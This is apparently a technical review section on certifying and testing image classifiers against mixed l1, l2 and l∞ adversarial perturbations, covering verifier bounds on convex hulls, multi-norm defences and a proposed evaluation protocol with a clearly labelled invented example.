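The upper bounds of 20.8% and 64.6% apply to the union. Croce and Hein used the hull to design the training penalty, but they computed these figures by running general verifiers on each ball separately and counting an image as certified if all three runs succeeded. Those verifiers can certify larger balls because they can follow a network from one polytope into the next, but beyond the first polytope the region of correct classification need not be convex. Croce and Hein don't report how many polytopes contained both balls at full size. That count would have given a certified affine accuracy.

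### One linear bound for the whole hull

Many verifiers use linear relaxation. They bound each rectified linear unit above and below with straight lines, then combine these lines into a linear lower bound on the network's margin over the input set. When that set is an lp ball, Hölder's inequality gives the bound's minimum directly, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) and *Closing the Loop* (2026) explain.

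The hull is hardly more difficult. If the linear function is w·r + c, the earlier formula for the hull's reach gives its minimum as

$$c - \max(\varepsilon_\infty \|w\|_1,\; \varepsilon_1 \|w\|_\infty)$$

The linear function has to stay below the margin throughout the hull, including the notches. A bound computed for one ball may not hold outside that ball.

The octagon example, with ε∞ = 2 and ε1 = 3, shows the difference. Write ReLU(z) for max(0, z), and suppose a small network has the margin

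$$m(r) = 1 - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z), \qquad z = r_1 - 2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - r_2)$$

The margin falls below 1 only where r₁ > 2 and r₁ + r₂ > 3. No point of the square or the diamond meets both conditions, so the margin is 1 throughout both. At the mixed point (2.5, 1), z is 0.5 and the margin is −1.

To bound z from above, the verifier replaces the inner unit with a line below it, α(1 − r₂), where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. Verifiers can tune such slopes with gradient methods to get the tightest bound. The best slope depends on the input set:

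| Input set | Best slope α | Upper bound on z | Its largest value | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (l∞) | 0 | r₁ − 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Diamond (l1) | 1 | r₁ + r₂ − 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Octagon (hull) | ½ | r₁ + ½r₂ − 2.5 | ½ | −1 |

The verifier proves robustness on the square and on the diamond, but with different slopes. No single slope works for both, because the bound on z equals α at the corner (2, 2) and 1 − α at the corner (3, 0). On the octagon, the verifier's bound is −1, which equals the margin at (2.5, 1). A tester who ran the verifier on each ball and used the worse result as a bound for the octagon would wrongly conclude that the margin is at least 1, when the true minimum is −1.

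In a deeper network, the verifier also has to estimate the range of every hidden unit's input before it can choose the lines, and those ranges must hold on the hull too. They are at least as wide as the ranges for either ball, so the lines fit less closely and the verifier may fail to certify images that resist every mixture.

Existing software could do much of this. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) introduced a general framework for linear relaxation that accepts input sets other than lp balls, and demonstrated it on sentences in which an attacker replaces words with synonyms. The main addition needed for the hull would be the formula above. A verifier that accepts only boxes would not work, because the smallest box around an l1 ball of radius 12 allows every colour value to change by 12 and so contains every valid image.

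### Splitting the problem can lose the mixtures

*Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem in control systems, where the region to certify is a union of polytopes. The method computes one linear bound on a function, valid across an enclosing box, then finds the bound's worst value on each polytope and keeps the worst of these. In one spacecraft-docking test, the function had to be negative for the craft to respect a speed limit. The bound reached +23.1 over the whole box, at a corner outside the region, but its worst value over the region itself was −0.82, which proved that the craft respected the limit.

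Their region is an octagon with a hole around the docking point. A linear function has the same maximum on a set and on its convex hull, so if the first check succeeds, it covers the hole as well. If the check fails, the verifier splits the box and computes a new linear bound for each part. The proof for each part then covers only the hull of the piece of the region inside that part, and these smaller hulls together may not fill the hull of the whole region.

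The same applies to norm balls. One run of linear relaxation on the union, with a single set of lines, also certifies the hull. If the verifier splits the union into parts, it may certify every part without certifying the notches, the regions of the hull outside the union. Specifying the hull as the input set from the start avoids this, because the parts then cover the whole hull however the verifier splits it.

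If the verifier removes images that break the pixel limits from each ball before taking the worse of the two minima, the proof covers only mixtures whose full-strength parts are both valid. In the earlier example of a linear classifier and a black image, the strongest valid l1 or l∞ attack moved the score by 6.4, but a mixture moved it by 9.1. If the image's score started 8 from the decision boundary, both certificates would be correct and the mixture would still succeed. Using the hull formula without pixel limits is safe, though it may reject some robust images.

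### The hull of few-pixel attacks

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen use a convex hull to speed up verification against attacks that change at most t pixels. They prove that a valid image is in the hull of these attacks when its fractional pixel changes add up to at most t. Without the limit on valid pixel values, the same condition gives a stretched l1 ball.

Their verifier calculates how far each pixel alone could lower the linear function, then adds up the t largest reductions, so it doesn't need to construct the hull. In their example with three pixels and t = 2, one unit starts at 3.95 and the pixels can lower it by 1.4, 3 and 11.55.

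| Input set | Reduction | Lower bound on the unit |
|---|---|---|
| All valid images | 1.4 + 3 + 11.55 | −12.0 |
| Few-pixel attacks, or their hull | 3 + 11.55 | −10.6 |
| Stretched l1 ball alone | 2 × 11.55 | −19.15 |

The tighter bounds on this and other units are just enough to prove that the example network's output is positive. Neither of the other sets gives bounds tight enough to prove this. The last row is surprising because, with many pixels, the stretched l1 ball has almost the same volume as the hull. Its few sharp corners add little volume, but they reach far outside the valid pixel range, and a linear function takes its extreme values at corners.

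Adding this calculation to CoVerD, the leading verifier for few-pixel attacks, made it 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks, with a geometric mean of 3.16. On its own, the calculation is often too imprecise to certify robust images. When an attacker could change any one pixel, the calculation certified 94 of the 97 robust images for one small MNIST network but none of the 61 for a CIFAR-10 network.

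CoVerD therefore divides the task into many smaller proofs, each allowing changes only within a chosen set of at most 200 pixels. Together they cover every few-pixel attack, but not the hull of those attacks, which includes faint noise across all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. This gap doesn't matter for Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, whose attacker can't average perturbations, but it would be serious for a tester who wanted to certify mixtures.

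### CURE certifies the union

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) introduces CURE, a family of methods that train a network so that a verifier can certify it in several norms. The training loss comes from interval bound propagation, which passes a box of inputs through the network layer by layer and calculates a range for each output. A box as large as the whole l∞ ball gives very loose ranges, so CURE first attacks the image and then propagates a much smaller box around the adversarial example.

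CURE trains networks for certified robustness under both l∞ and l2, but not l1, because Jiang and colleagues consider the available l1 bounds looser and say they require more computation. The simplest versions train on the average of the two losses or on the larger one. CURE-Scratch adds two techniques. Bound alignment encourages similar certified margins under the two norms on images where the training bounds already prove robustness under one of them. Gradient projection adds the parts of an ordinary training update that point in roughly the same direction as the certified update. CURE-Finetune instead applies bound alignment to a network that has already had certified l∞ training.

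The table gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for ε∞ = 8/255, ε2 = 0.5 and ε1 = 1.

| Training | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| l2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| CURE-Max | 51.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 16.8 |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

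CURE-Finetune has the highest union accuracy, but its accuracy on clean images is more than eleven points lower than with l∞ training. On MNIST, with larger budgets, CURE-Scratch raises certified union accuracy from 38.5% to 70.5%. The abstract's figures of 32.0% for MNIST and 25.8% for CIFAR-10 are gains over l∞ training in percentage points, although the wording suggests they are accuracies.

Jiang and colleagues define their threat model as the union of the three balls and certify each norm with α,β-CROWN, a linear-relaxation verifier that also splits hard problems into parts. An attacker could raise every colour value by 4/255 and one of them by a further 0.5, using half of the l∞ budget and half of the l1 budget. The resulting perturbation lies outside all three balls, and its l2 norm is about 1.01, twice the l2 budget. CURE's union certificates don't cover it, so 29.3% is a lower bound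 on union accuracy but not on affine accuracy.

### Covering both balls with one l2 ball

An l2 ball is convex, so one l2 certificate that is large enough to contain the l1 and l∞ balls would cover all their mixtures. The l2 ball's radius would have to be at least

$$\max(\varepsilon_1,\; \varepsilon_\infty \sqrt d)$$

With the standard CIFAR-10 budgets, an l2 ball needs a radius of only 1.74 to contain the l∞ ball, but it needs a radius of 12 to contain the l1 ball, because an l1 attacker may put the whole budget into one colour value. An l2 ball of radius 12 also contains perturbations that change every colour value by 55 steps out of 255 or turn 48 black pixels white. A classifier would have to resist all of these to be certified.

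Pixel limits reduce the radius needed to cover the hull to √12, or about 3.46, since no pixel value can change by more than 1. That is still far beyond current certificates. *LipNeXt* (2026) compares networks whose design limits how fast their outputs can change, at l2 radii of up to 108/255, or 0.42, which is about an eighth of the necessary radius. At 0.42, the best CIFAR-10 network in its main comparison has certificates for 49.0% of images.

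Randomized smoothing, another source of strong l2 certificates, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Gaussian noise gives an l2 certificate, which also covers the l1 ball of the same radius and any mixture of the two. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) add a second smoothed classifier that uses uniform noise, which is better suited to l1. When the two classifiers agree on the label, the method keeps the larger certified radius for each norm. For one CIFAR-10 network, this raised the average l1 radius from 0.742 to 0.783 and left the average l2 radius at 0.742. The extra l1 radius is certified using a different smoothed classifier, so it doesn't extend to mixtures.

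At small budgets, certifying a single l2 ball is a practical way to cover the affine set. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that researchers already convert l2 guarantees from Gaussian smoothing into guarantees for other norms. On CIFAR-10, an l2 ball of radius 0.5 contains the l1 ball of radius 0.5 and the l∞ ball of radius 2.3/255. Jiang and colleagues also test CURE at ε∞ = 2/255, ε2 = 0.25 and ε1 = 0.5, and all three balls fit inside that l2 ball.

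Their l2-trained network has certificates of radius 0.5 for 56.5% of images, so its affine accuracy at these smaller budgets is at least 56.5%. CURE-Scratch has a certified union accuracy of 61.2% at the same budgets. The l2 certificates cover about five percentage points fewer images, but they hold for every mixture.

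## Should tests of multi-norm defences include mixed attacks?

Tests of multi-norm defences should include mixed attacks, but testers should report the result alongside union accuracy, as a separate figure. Union accuracy measures the robustness that a defence's designers claim, while affine accuracy measures how much that robustness helps against an attacker who can combine small changes. The defences and evaluation methods from 2024 to 2026 discussed below all use one perturbation type at a time in their attacks, and none of the papers introducing them includes a mixed attack in its main results.

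### How researchers test multi-norm defences now

Papers usually test a multi-norm defence by attacking each image under l∞, l2 and l1 in turn and counting it as robust if all three attacks fail. The usual tool is AutoAttack, which Wang and colleagues describe in *Generalist++* as a combination of two versions of PGD with FAB and Square Attack. Square Attack is the only one of the four that needs no gradients.

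Jiang and Singh define the threat model for RAMP as the union of the three norm balls. They designed RAMP after seeing an l∞-trained network lose much of its l∞ robustness during a single pass of l1 training. RAMP attacks each training image under both norms and penalises differences between the network's predictions on the two perturbed copies, but only for images the network still classifies correctly under l∞. It combines this penalty with the "max" loss and adds the parts of an ordinary training update that point in a similar direction to the adversarial update. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch with RAMP reaches a union accuracy of 44.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.0% for "max" and 42.4% for E-AT.

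*S2O* adds another penalty to RAMP to reduce correlations between the network's weights. Two other defences start from a pair of networks, one robust to l∞ attacks and the other to l1 attacks. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-ℓp Attacks* (Wang, Li and Hero, 2024) presents ERMC, which trains a curve of networks connecting the two and averages the outputs of up to five networks along it. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) takes parts of several networks from such a curve and uses them as "experts" inside one network. A small component called a router picks an expert for each image.

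The table gives each defence's best reported union accuracy in its main comparison at the listed budgets. The last column is the l2 budget divided by the l2 radius of the l1 and l∞ hull.

| Defence | Data | ε∞ | ε2 | ε1 | Union accuracy (%) | ε2 ÷ hull radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP, Jiang and Singh | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 53.3 | 0.81 |
| RAMP, Jiang and Singh | ImageNet | 4/255 | 2 | 255 | 29.1 | 1.00 |
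| *S2O* | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 59.9 | 1.63 |
| *S2O* | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.5 | 12 | 37.5 | 2.44 |
| ERMC, Wang, Li and Hero | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1 | 12 | 51.4 | 1.63 |
| CurveMoE, Zhang and Wang | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 18.2 | 0.81 |
| CurveMoE, Zhang and Wang | ImageNet-100 | 4/255 | 2 | 75 | 39.7 | 1.84 |

These scores can't be used to rank the defences, because the data, budgets and networks differ. RAMP's 53.3%, for example, comes from fine-tuning a very large network already trained on extra data.

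Some of the figures also overstate union accuracy. Wang, Li and Hero calculate ERMC's 51.4% union accuracy from three basic PGD attacks, but the same model has only 49.3% accuracy under AutoAttack with l∞ perturbations alone, so its union accuracy can't be higher than that. Their table also lists an l∞-trained network with 21.9% accuracy under the union of all three PGD attacks but 16.6% under the l1 PGD attack alone, which is impossible.

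Zhang and Wang tested CurveMoE with an l∞ attack that pushes the router towards the l1 expert and makes that expert fail. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 14.6% under this attack, compared with 19.7% under l∞ AutoAttack. If the attack stayed within the usual l∞ budget and the score is for the whole network, true union accuracy is at most 14.6%, not 18.2%.

The standard score can improve while the network gets weaker. When Zhang and Wang allowed more specialised experts on ImageNet-100, accuracy under l∞ AutoAttack rose from 42.0% to 47.5%, but accuracy under the router attack fell from 38.2% to 15.7%. Mixed attacks would be a natural next test for this design, because the router would have to choose between an l1 expert and an l∞ expert for an image that contains both kinds of noise.

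Papers about evaluation also treat perturbation types separately. Scionis and colleagues tested 30 defences under l0, l1, l2 and l∞ and ranked them once for each norm, without a union score. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses 21 attacks, including fog, snow, blur and JPEG compression, and reports weighted averages, so a high score against one attack can make up for a low score against another. Its CIFAR-10 network averages 51.8%, but the share of images it classifies correctly under all 21 attacks could be far lower.

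### Mixing weights or training steps

Several of these defences mix something, but not perturbations. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, even use the term "affine combinations". They average the parameters of networks trained against different norms:

$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

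Some of the w's can be negative, unlike the weights in an affine attack. For l∞ robustness on ImageNet, the best combination of an l∞-trained network and its l2-fine-tuned copy used a negative weight.

A soup averages the parameters of classifiers, whereas an affine attack changes the image. Networks are non-linear in both parameters and images, so we can infer little about one kind of averaging from success with the other. On CIFAR-10, the soup with the highest union accuracy combined only l∞ and l1 networks and reached 42.0%, compared with 47.2% for "max" training. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues measured this union accuracy in the ordinary way, with separate attacks under the three norms.

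Training methods can also sound like mixed attacks. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes its ImageNet training as using an "ℓ∞ + ℓ1 joint norm", but its multi-norm algorithm draws one norm for each batch of images. Multi steepest descent (MSD), which both ERMC and CurveMoE use in training, is closer to a mixed attack. At each step, MSD tries a move under every norm and keeps the one with the highest loss, so an l1 move can follow an l∞ move. However, it projects each candidate onto that norm's ball, so the final perturbation always lies inside a single ball and the network never trains on a mixture outside the union.

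### How much of the affine set does an l2 test reach?

At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the standard l2 test stays inside the hull of the l∞ and l1 balls. The share of the affine budget that an l2 perturbation of size 0.5 uses depends on how the attacker spreads the change:

| How the attacker spreads the change | Share of the affine budget |
|---|---|
| All in one colour value | 4% |
| Evenly over all 3,072 values | 29% |
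| Evenly over 382 values | 81% |

The last figure is about the maximum. The l2 ball is inside the convex hull of the l∞ and l1 balls, so adding l2 noise to a mixture doesn't give the attacker any new perturbations. A tester can therefore mix l∞ and l1 alone.

That changes when the last column of the earlier table exceeds 1. The l2 ball then sticks out of the hull, and the attacker can gain from mixing all three types:

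$$r = \beta_\infty r_\infty + \beta_2 r_2 + \beta_1 r_1, \qquad \beta_\infty + \beta_2 + \beta_1 = 1$$

The mixing weights, β, are all at least zero. Under the S2O budgets of 8/255 for l∞, 1.5 for l2 and 12 for l1, a full-strength l2 perturbation can change 400 colour values by 0.075 each, and a full-strength l1 perturbation can raise twelve others from 0 to 1. Adding half of each changes the 400 values by 0.0375 and the twelve by 0.5. The result has an l2 norm of about 1.9, so it lies outside the l2 ball, and it is also outside the l∞ and l1 balls. It isn't a mixture of l∞ and l1 noise, because its 382.5 largest changes add up to about 19.9 and the limit for such a mixture is 12. Neither a union test nor an affine test that mixes only l∞ and l1 noise would include it.

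Three-way mixtures matter for more than half of the settings in the table, and also for some other ImageNet tests. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues use an l2 budget of 4 where the hull radius is 2.0. Scionis and colleagues use budgets of 4/255, 3 and 40, which make the l2 budget 3.8 times the hull radius of 0.79. The linear result still holds for three types. The furthest that the three-way hull reaches in direction w is

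$$\max(\varepsilon_\infty \|w\|_1,\; \varepsilon_2 \|w\|_2,\; \varepsilon_1 \|w\|_\infty)$$

and a single perturbation type can always reach that far. Apart from pixel limits, a three-way mixture therefore gains nothing against a linear classifier.

### Is a mixture a fair attack?

Defenders can object that they never claimed the network would resist mixtures. If Jiang and Singh say that a network resists perturbations in three norm balls, a perturbation outside all three doesn't prove them wrong, however often it succeeds. Threat models need a boundary, and a tester who can extend it afterwards can break any defence. Instead of the hull, a tester could equally choose full-budget combinations, as Rowe and colleagues did for noise with rotations, or budgets 10% larger than the stated ones.

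Another objection is that mixed attacks take more computation. In Scionis and colleagues' tests, AutoAttack already needed up to about 7,600 forward and backward passes per image for a single norm, and searching over mixing weights adds to that. The best evidence on norm mixtures so far is a drop in accuracy of about three percentage points on one network in 2019, and part of that drop may have come from extra search.

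The first objection doesn't justify leaving mixtures out, although it is right about what a successful mixture proves. Researchers already test defences outside their stated threat models and find the results useful. Jiang and Singh, for example, tested RAMP against six attacks it had not been trained on, including fog, snow and an elastic warp. It kept 26.1% accuracy under the union of the six, compared with 24.4% for "max" and 21.9% for E-AT. They present this as a measure of how well robustness generalises, and affine accuracy could serve the same purpose. It would also be easier to interpret than accuracy under fog, because the attacker uses only the noise types and budgets the defence was trained on.

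Mixed attacks are more relevant to the claims of some defences, such as E-AT and ERMC, whose training on l1 and l∞ alone is justified by the hull theorem. The theorem requires the classifier to be correct throughout the hull, and an affine attack tests this condition directly. If the attack succeeds on an image that withstands both single-type attacks, the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to that image, even if the network resists l2 attacks on it.

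Researchers' reasons for studying several perturbation types also apply to mixtures. Jiang and Singh point out that a real attacker need not keep to one norm. Wang, Wei and colleagues write that deployed models may face pixel-level attacks and distortions such as blur at the same time. Talluri (2026), who presents the robustness-testing framework *AUTO-ART*, criticises single-norm testing because real attackers combine spatial, semantic and compression changes. Yet they all report results for one perturbation type at a time, or the worst or average of those results.

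Even a small effect could matter for comparisons between defences. S2O improves on RAMP's union accuracy by 0.8 points at one set of budgets and 0.4 at the other, and RAMP leads "max" by 0.6 points with a ResNet-18. If mixed attacks lowered the leading network's accuracy by three points and the other's by only one, their order would change. The published figures don't show whether this happens.

### Does a mixture look any larger?

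Norm balls are a stand-in for changes that a person would overlook or consider unimportant. So the case for mixtures is strongest if a mixture looks no larger than the perturbations that a union test already allows. Suppose that D(r) measures how large a perturbation looks and that D is convex, as every norm is. Then

$$D\big(\beta r_1 + (1-\beta) r_2\big) \le \beta D(r_1) + (1-\beta) D(r_2) \le \max\big(D(r_1), D(r_2)\big)$$

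A tester who accepts both parts at full strength must then accept the mixture too.

The earlier mixture, which raises every colour value of a black image by 4/255 and twelve of them by a further 0.5, is an example. It exceeds all three standard budgets, but under each norm one of its full-strength parts is larger still:

| Norm | Budget | l∞ part at full strength | l1 part at full strength | Mixture |
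|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 0.031 | 0.031 | 1 | 0.52 |
| l2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| l1 | 12 | 96 | 12 | 54 |

Counting the colour values changed by more than 8/255 leads to the same conclusion, even though this count isn't convex. An l1 attacker can change up to 382 values by that much. An affine perturbation can't change more, because if it changed 383 values by more than 8/255, the 382 largest changes plus half of the next would exceed the limit of 12.

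Human vision may not follow any convex measure, though. Faint noise could hide a few altered pixels, or it could draw attention to an otherwise smooth area where they stand out. The defence papers don't measure how visible mixtures are. The nearest evidence comes from Jordan and colleagues, who found that an equal mixture of noise and warps had a smaller average LPIPS distance than either alone. But LPIPS only approximates human judgement, and a warp looks different from a few bright pixels. Researchers could settle the question for l∞ and l1 by showing people an original image beside a perturbed copy and comparing how often they notice the mixture with how often they notice each full-strength part.

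### Separating mixing from extra search

Even if a mixture is a fair attack, a drop in accuracy may have other causes. The following test is a proposal that combines fixes for weaknesses in the 2019 experiment with practices from later work:

1. Attack every image with each perturbation type alone, and keep the images that withstand all of these attacks.
2. Attack the remaining images with mixtures, trying many mixing weights on each, including 0 and 1.
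3. Attack the same images again with single perturbation types, using as much computation as step 2.
4. Compare the results of steps 2 and 3 image by image.
5. Attack the images that are still correct with mixtures found without gradients.

Running mixed attacks only on the images that survive step 1 saves computation, because any image broken by a single-type attack has already failed the affine test.

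For two perturbation types, the tester could try β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, then search more finely around the value with the highest loss. Fixed values avoid the gaps that random draws can leave. For three types, steps of 0.2 give 21 combinations, the same grid that Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues used to choose weights for their soups. The l1 part should use an exact projection that respects pixel limits, and its step length should shrink with its share of the budget.

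The control in step 3 needs a common measure of computation, and Scionis and colleagues count every forward and backward pass through the network. Suppose each of the eleven values of β gets two restarts of 100 steps. The nine values between 0 and 1 then need 7,200 passes, because each step computes two gradients and each gradient takes a forward and a backward pass. The two endpoints need another 800, so the control would get 8,000 passes per image, for instance 4,000 for l∞ and 4,000 for l1. If a finer search over β used more passes, the control would have to get the same number of extra passes.

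Scionis and colleagues' results indicate how much extra search alone can lower measured accuracy. On one l∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, raising the allowance from 4,000 to 12,000 passes lowered l1 accuracy from 7.0% to 4.4%. This 2.6-point drop is almost as large as the loss that Tramèr and Boneh measured for norm mixtures. On the only network in the pool trained on all three norms, the same increase lowered l1 accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 40.7% to 40.3%. Extra search may therefore explain less of the accuracy loss on multi-norm defences, but one network isn't enough evidence to justify leaving out the control.

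Certificates would be an even stronger control. If a verifier has certified an image against the full l∞ and l1 balls, any mixture that changes its label must succeed because of the mixing, or because one of the mixed perturbations would push pixels outside the valid range at full strength. CURE's networks come with separate certificates of this kind, so they are good candidates for an affine attack.

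Step 5 guards against gradient masking. A simple version would propose a random change to one part of the mixture, keep it if the loss rises, and repeat. Square Attack searches this way for single norms. If the random search fools the network on many images where the gradient-based attack failed, the tester shouldn't trust the affine accuracy from step 2. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own attacks, which all use gradients. For a network with a router, the tester should also include an attack designed to cause routing errors, since AutoAttack missed those errors in CurveMoE.

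Results at a single budget can also be misleading. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 budget, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. They recommend plotting accuracy against perturbation size. A tester can do this for mixtures by multiplying all the budgets by the same factor, which scales the affine set without changing its shape.

### An example with invented numbers

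Suppose a model correctly classifies 460 of 1,000 test images under every single-type attack in step 1, so the measured union accuracy is 46.0%. The tester then attacks those 460 images with mixtures and, separately, with more single-type attacks using the same amount of compute. All the counts in this example are invented.

| | Withstands the mixtures | Falls to a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| **Withstands the extra single-type attacks** | 425 | 22 |
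| **Falls to an extra single-type attack** | 4 | 9 |

The mixtures defeat 31 images, the same number as in the 2019 experiment. A tester without a control would report that mixing lowered accuracy from 46.0% to 42.9%. But the extra single-type attacks also defeat nine of those 31 images, along with four others, which lowers the union accuracy from 46.0% to 44.7%. The 425 images that survive every attack give an affine accuracy of 42.5%. The tester can therefore attribute a drop of 22 images, or 2.2 points, to mixing.

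Only mixtures broke 22 of the images, while only single-type attacks broke four. If both searches were equally good at finding failures, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,900 trials, so the mixed search clearly found more. With 1,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval for the 2.2 points is about 1.5 to 3.3.

The tester would then check the 22 mixtures' parts at full strength. If six mixtures contain a part that leaves the valid pixel range, only the other 16 show that the region of correct classification isn't convex. All 22 still count towards affine accuracy if the threat model limits pixel values only in the final image. Finally, if the gradient-free search defeats three of the 425 remaining images, affine accuracy falls to 42.2% and there is little sign of masking. If it defeated 100, the earlier figures would be very unreliable.

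### Setting budgets for rotations and other transformations

Tests that mix noise with rotations and shifts also need a rule for dividing the rotation budget, because half of it can mean half the maximum angle or half of all the allowed transformations. The tester should state which rule applies and, if computation allows, report affine accuracy under both. A large difference between the two would mean that the result depends more on how the budget is divided than on the network.

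The full-strength limits also need a justification. Wang, Wei and colleagues set theirs by how much damage each attack does. For an attack with limit ε, they measure a reference network's accuracy and then replace the limit with

$$(\lambda + \text{accuracy}) \times \varepsilon$$

where λ is a constant that they choose for the attack. They repeat this until accuracy falls between 20% and 60% for most attacks. With λ = 0.6, for example, an attack that leaves 10% accuracy would have its limit cut to 70% of the old value. The procedure stops one attack from being far stronger than the rest, so a third of one budget and two-thirds of another are at least roughly comparable.

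However, it doesn't make the attacks equally visible. Calibrating the limits on the defence under test would also give weak networks smaller attacks, so the tester should calibrate on a separate reference network and fix the limits before running any mixtures.
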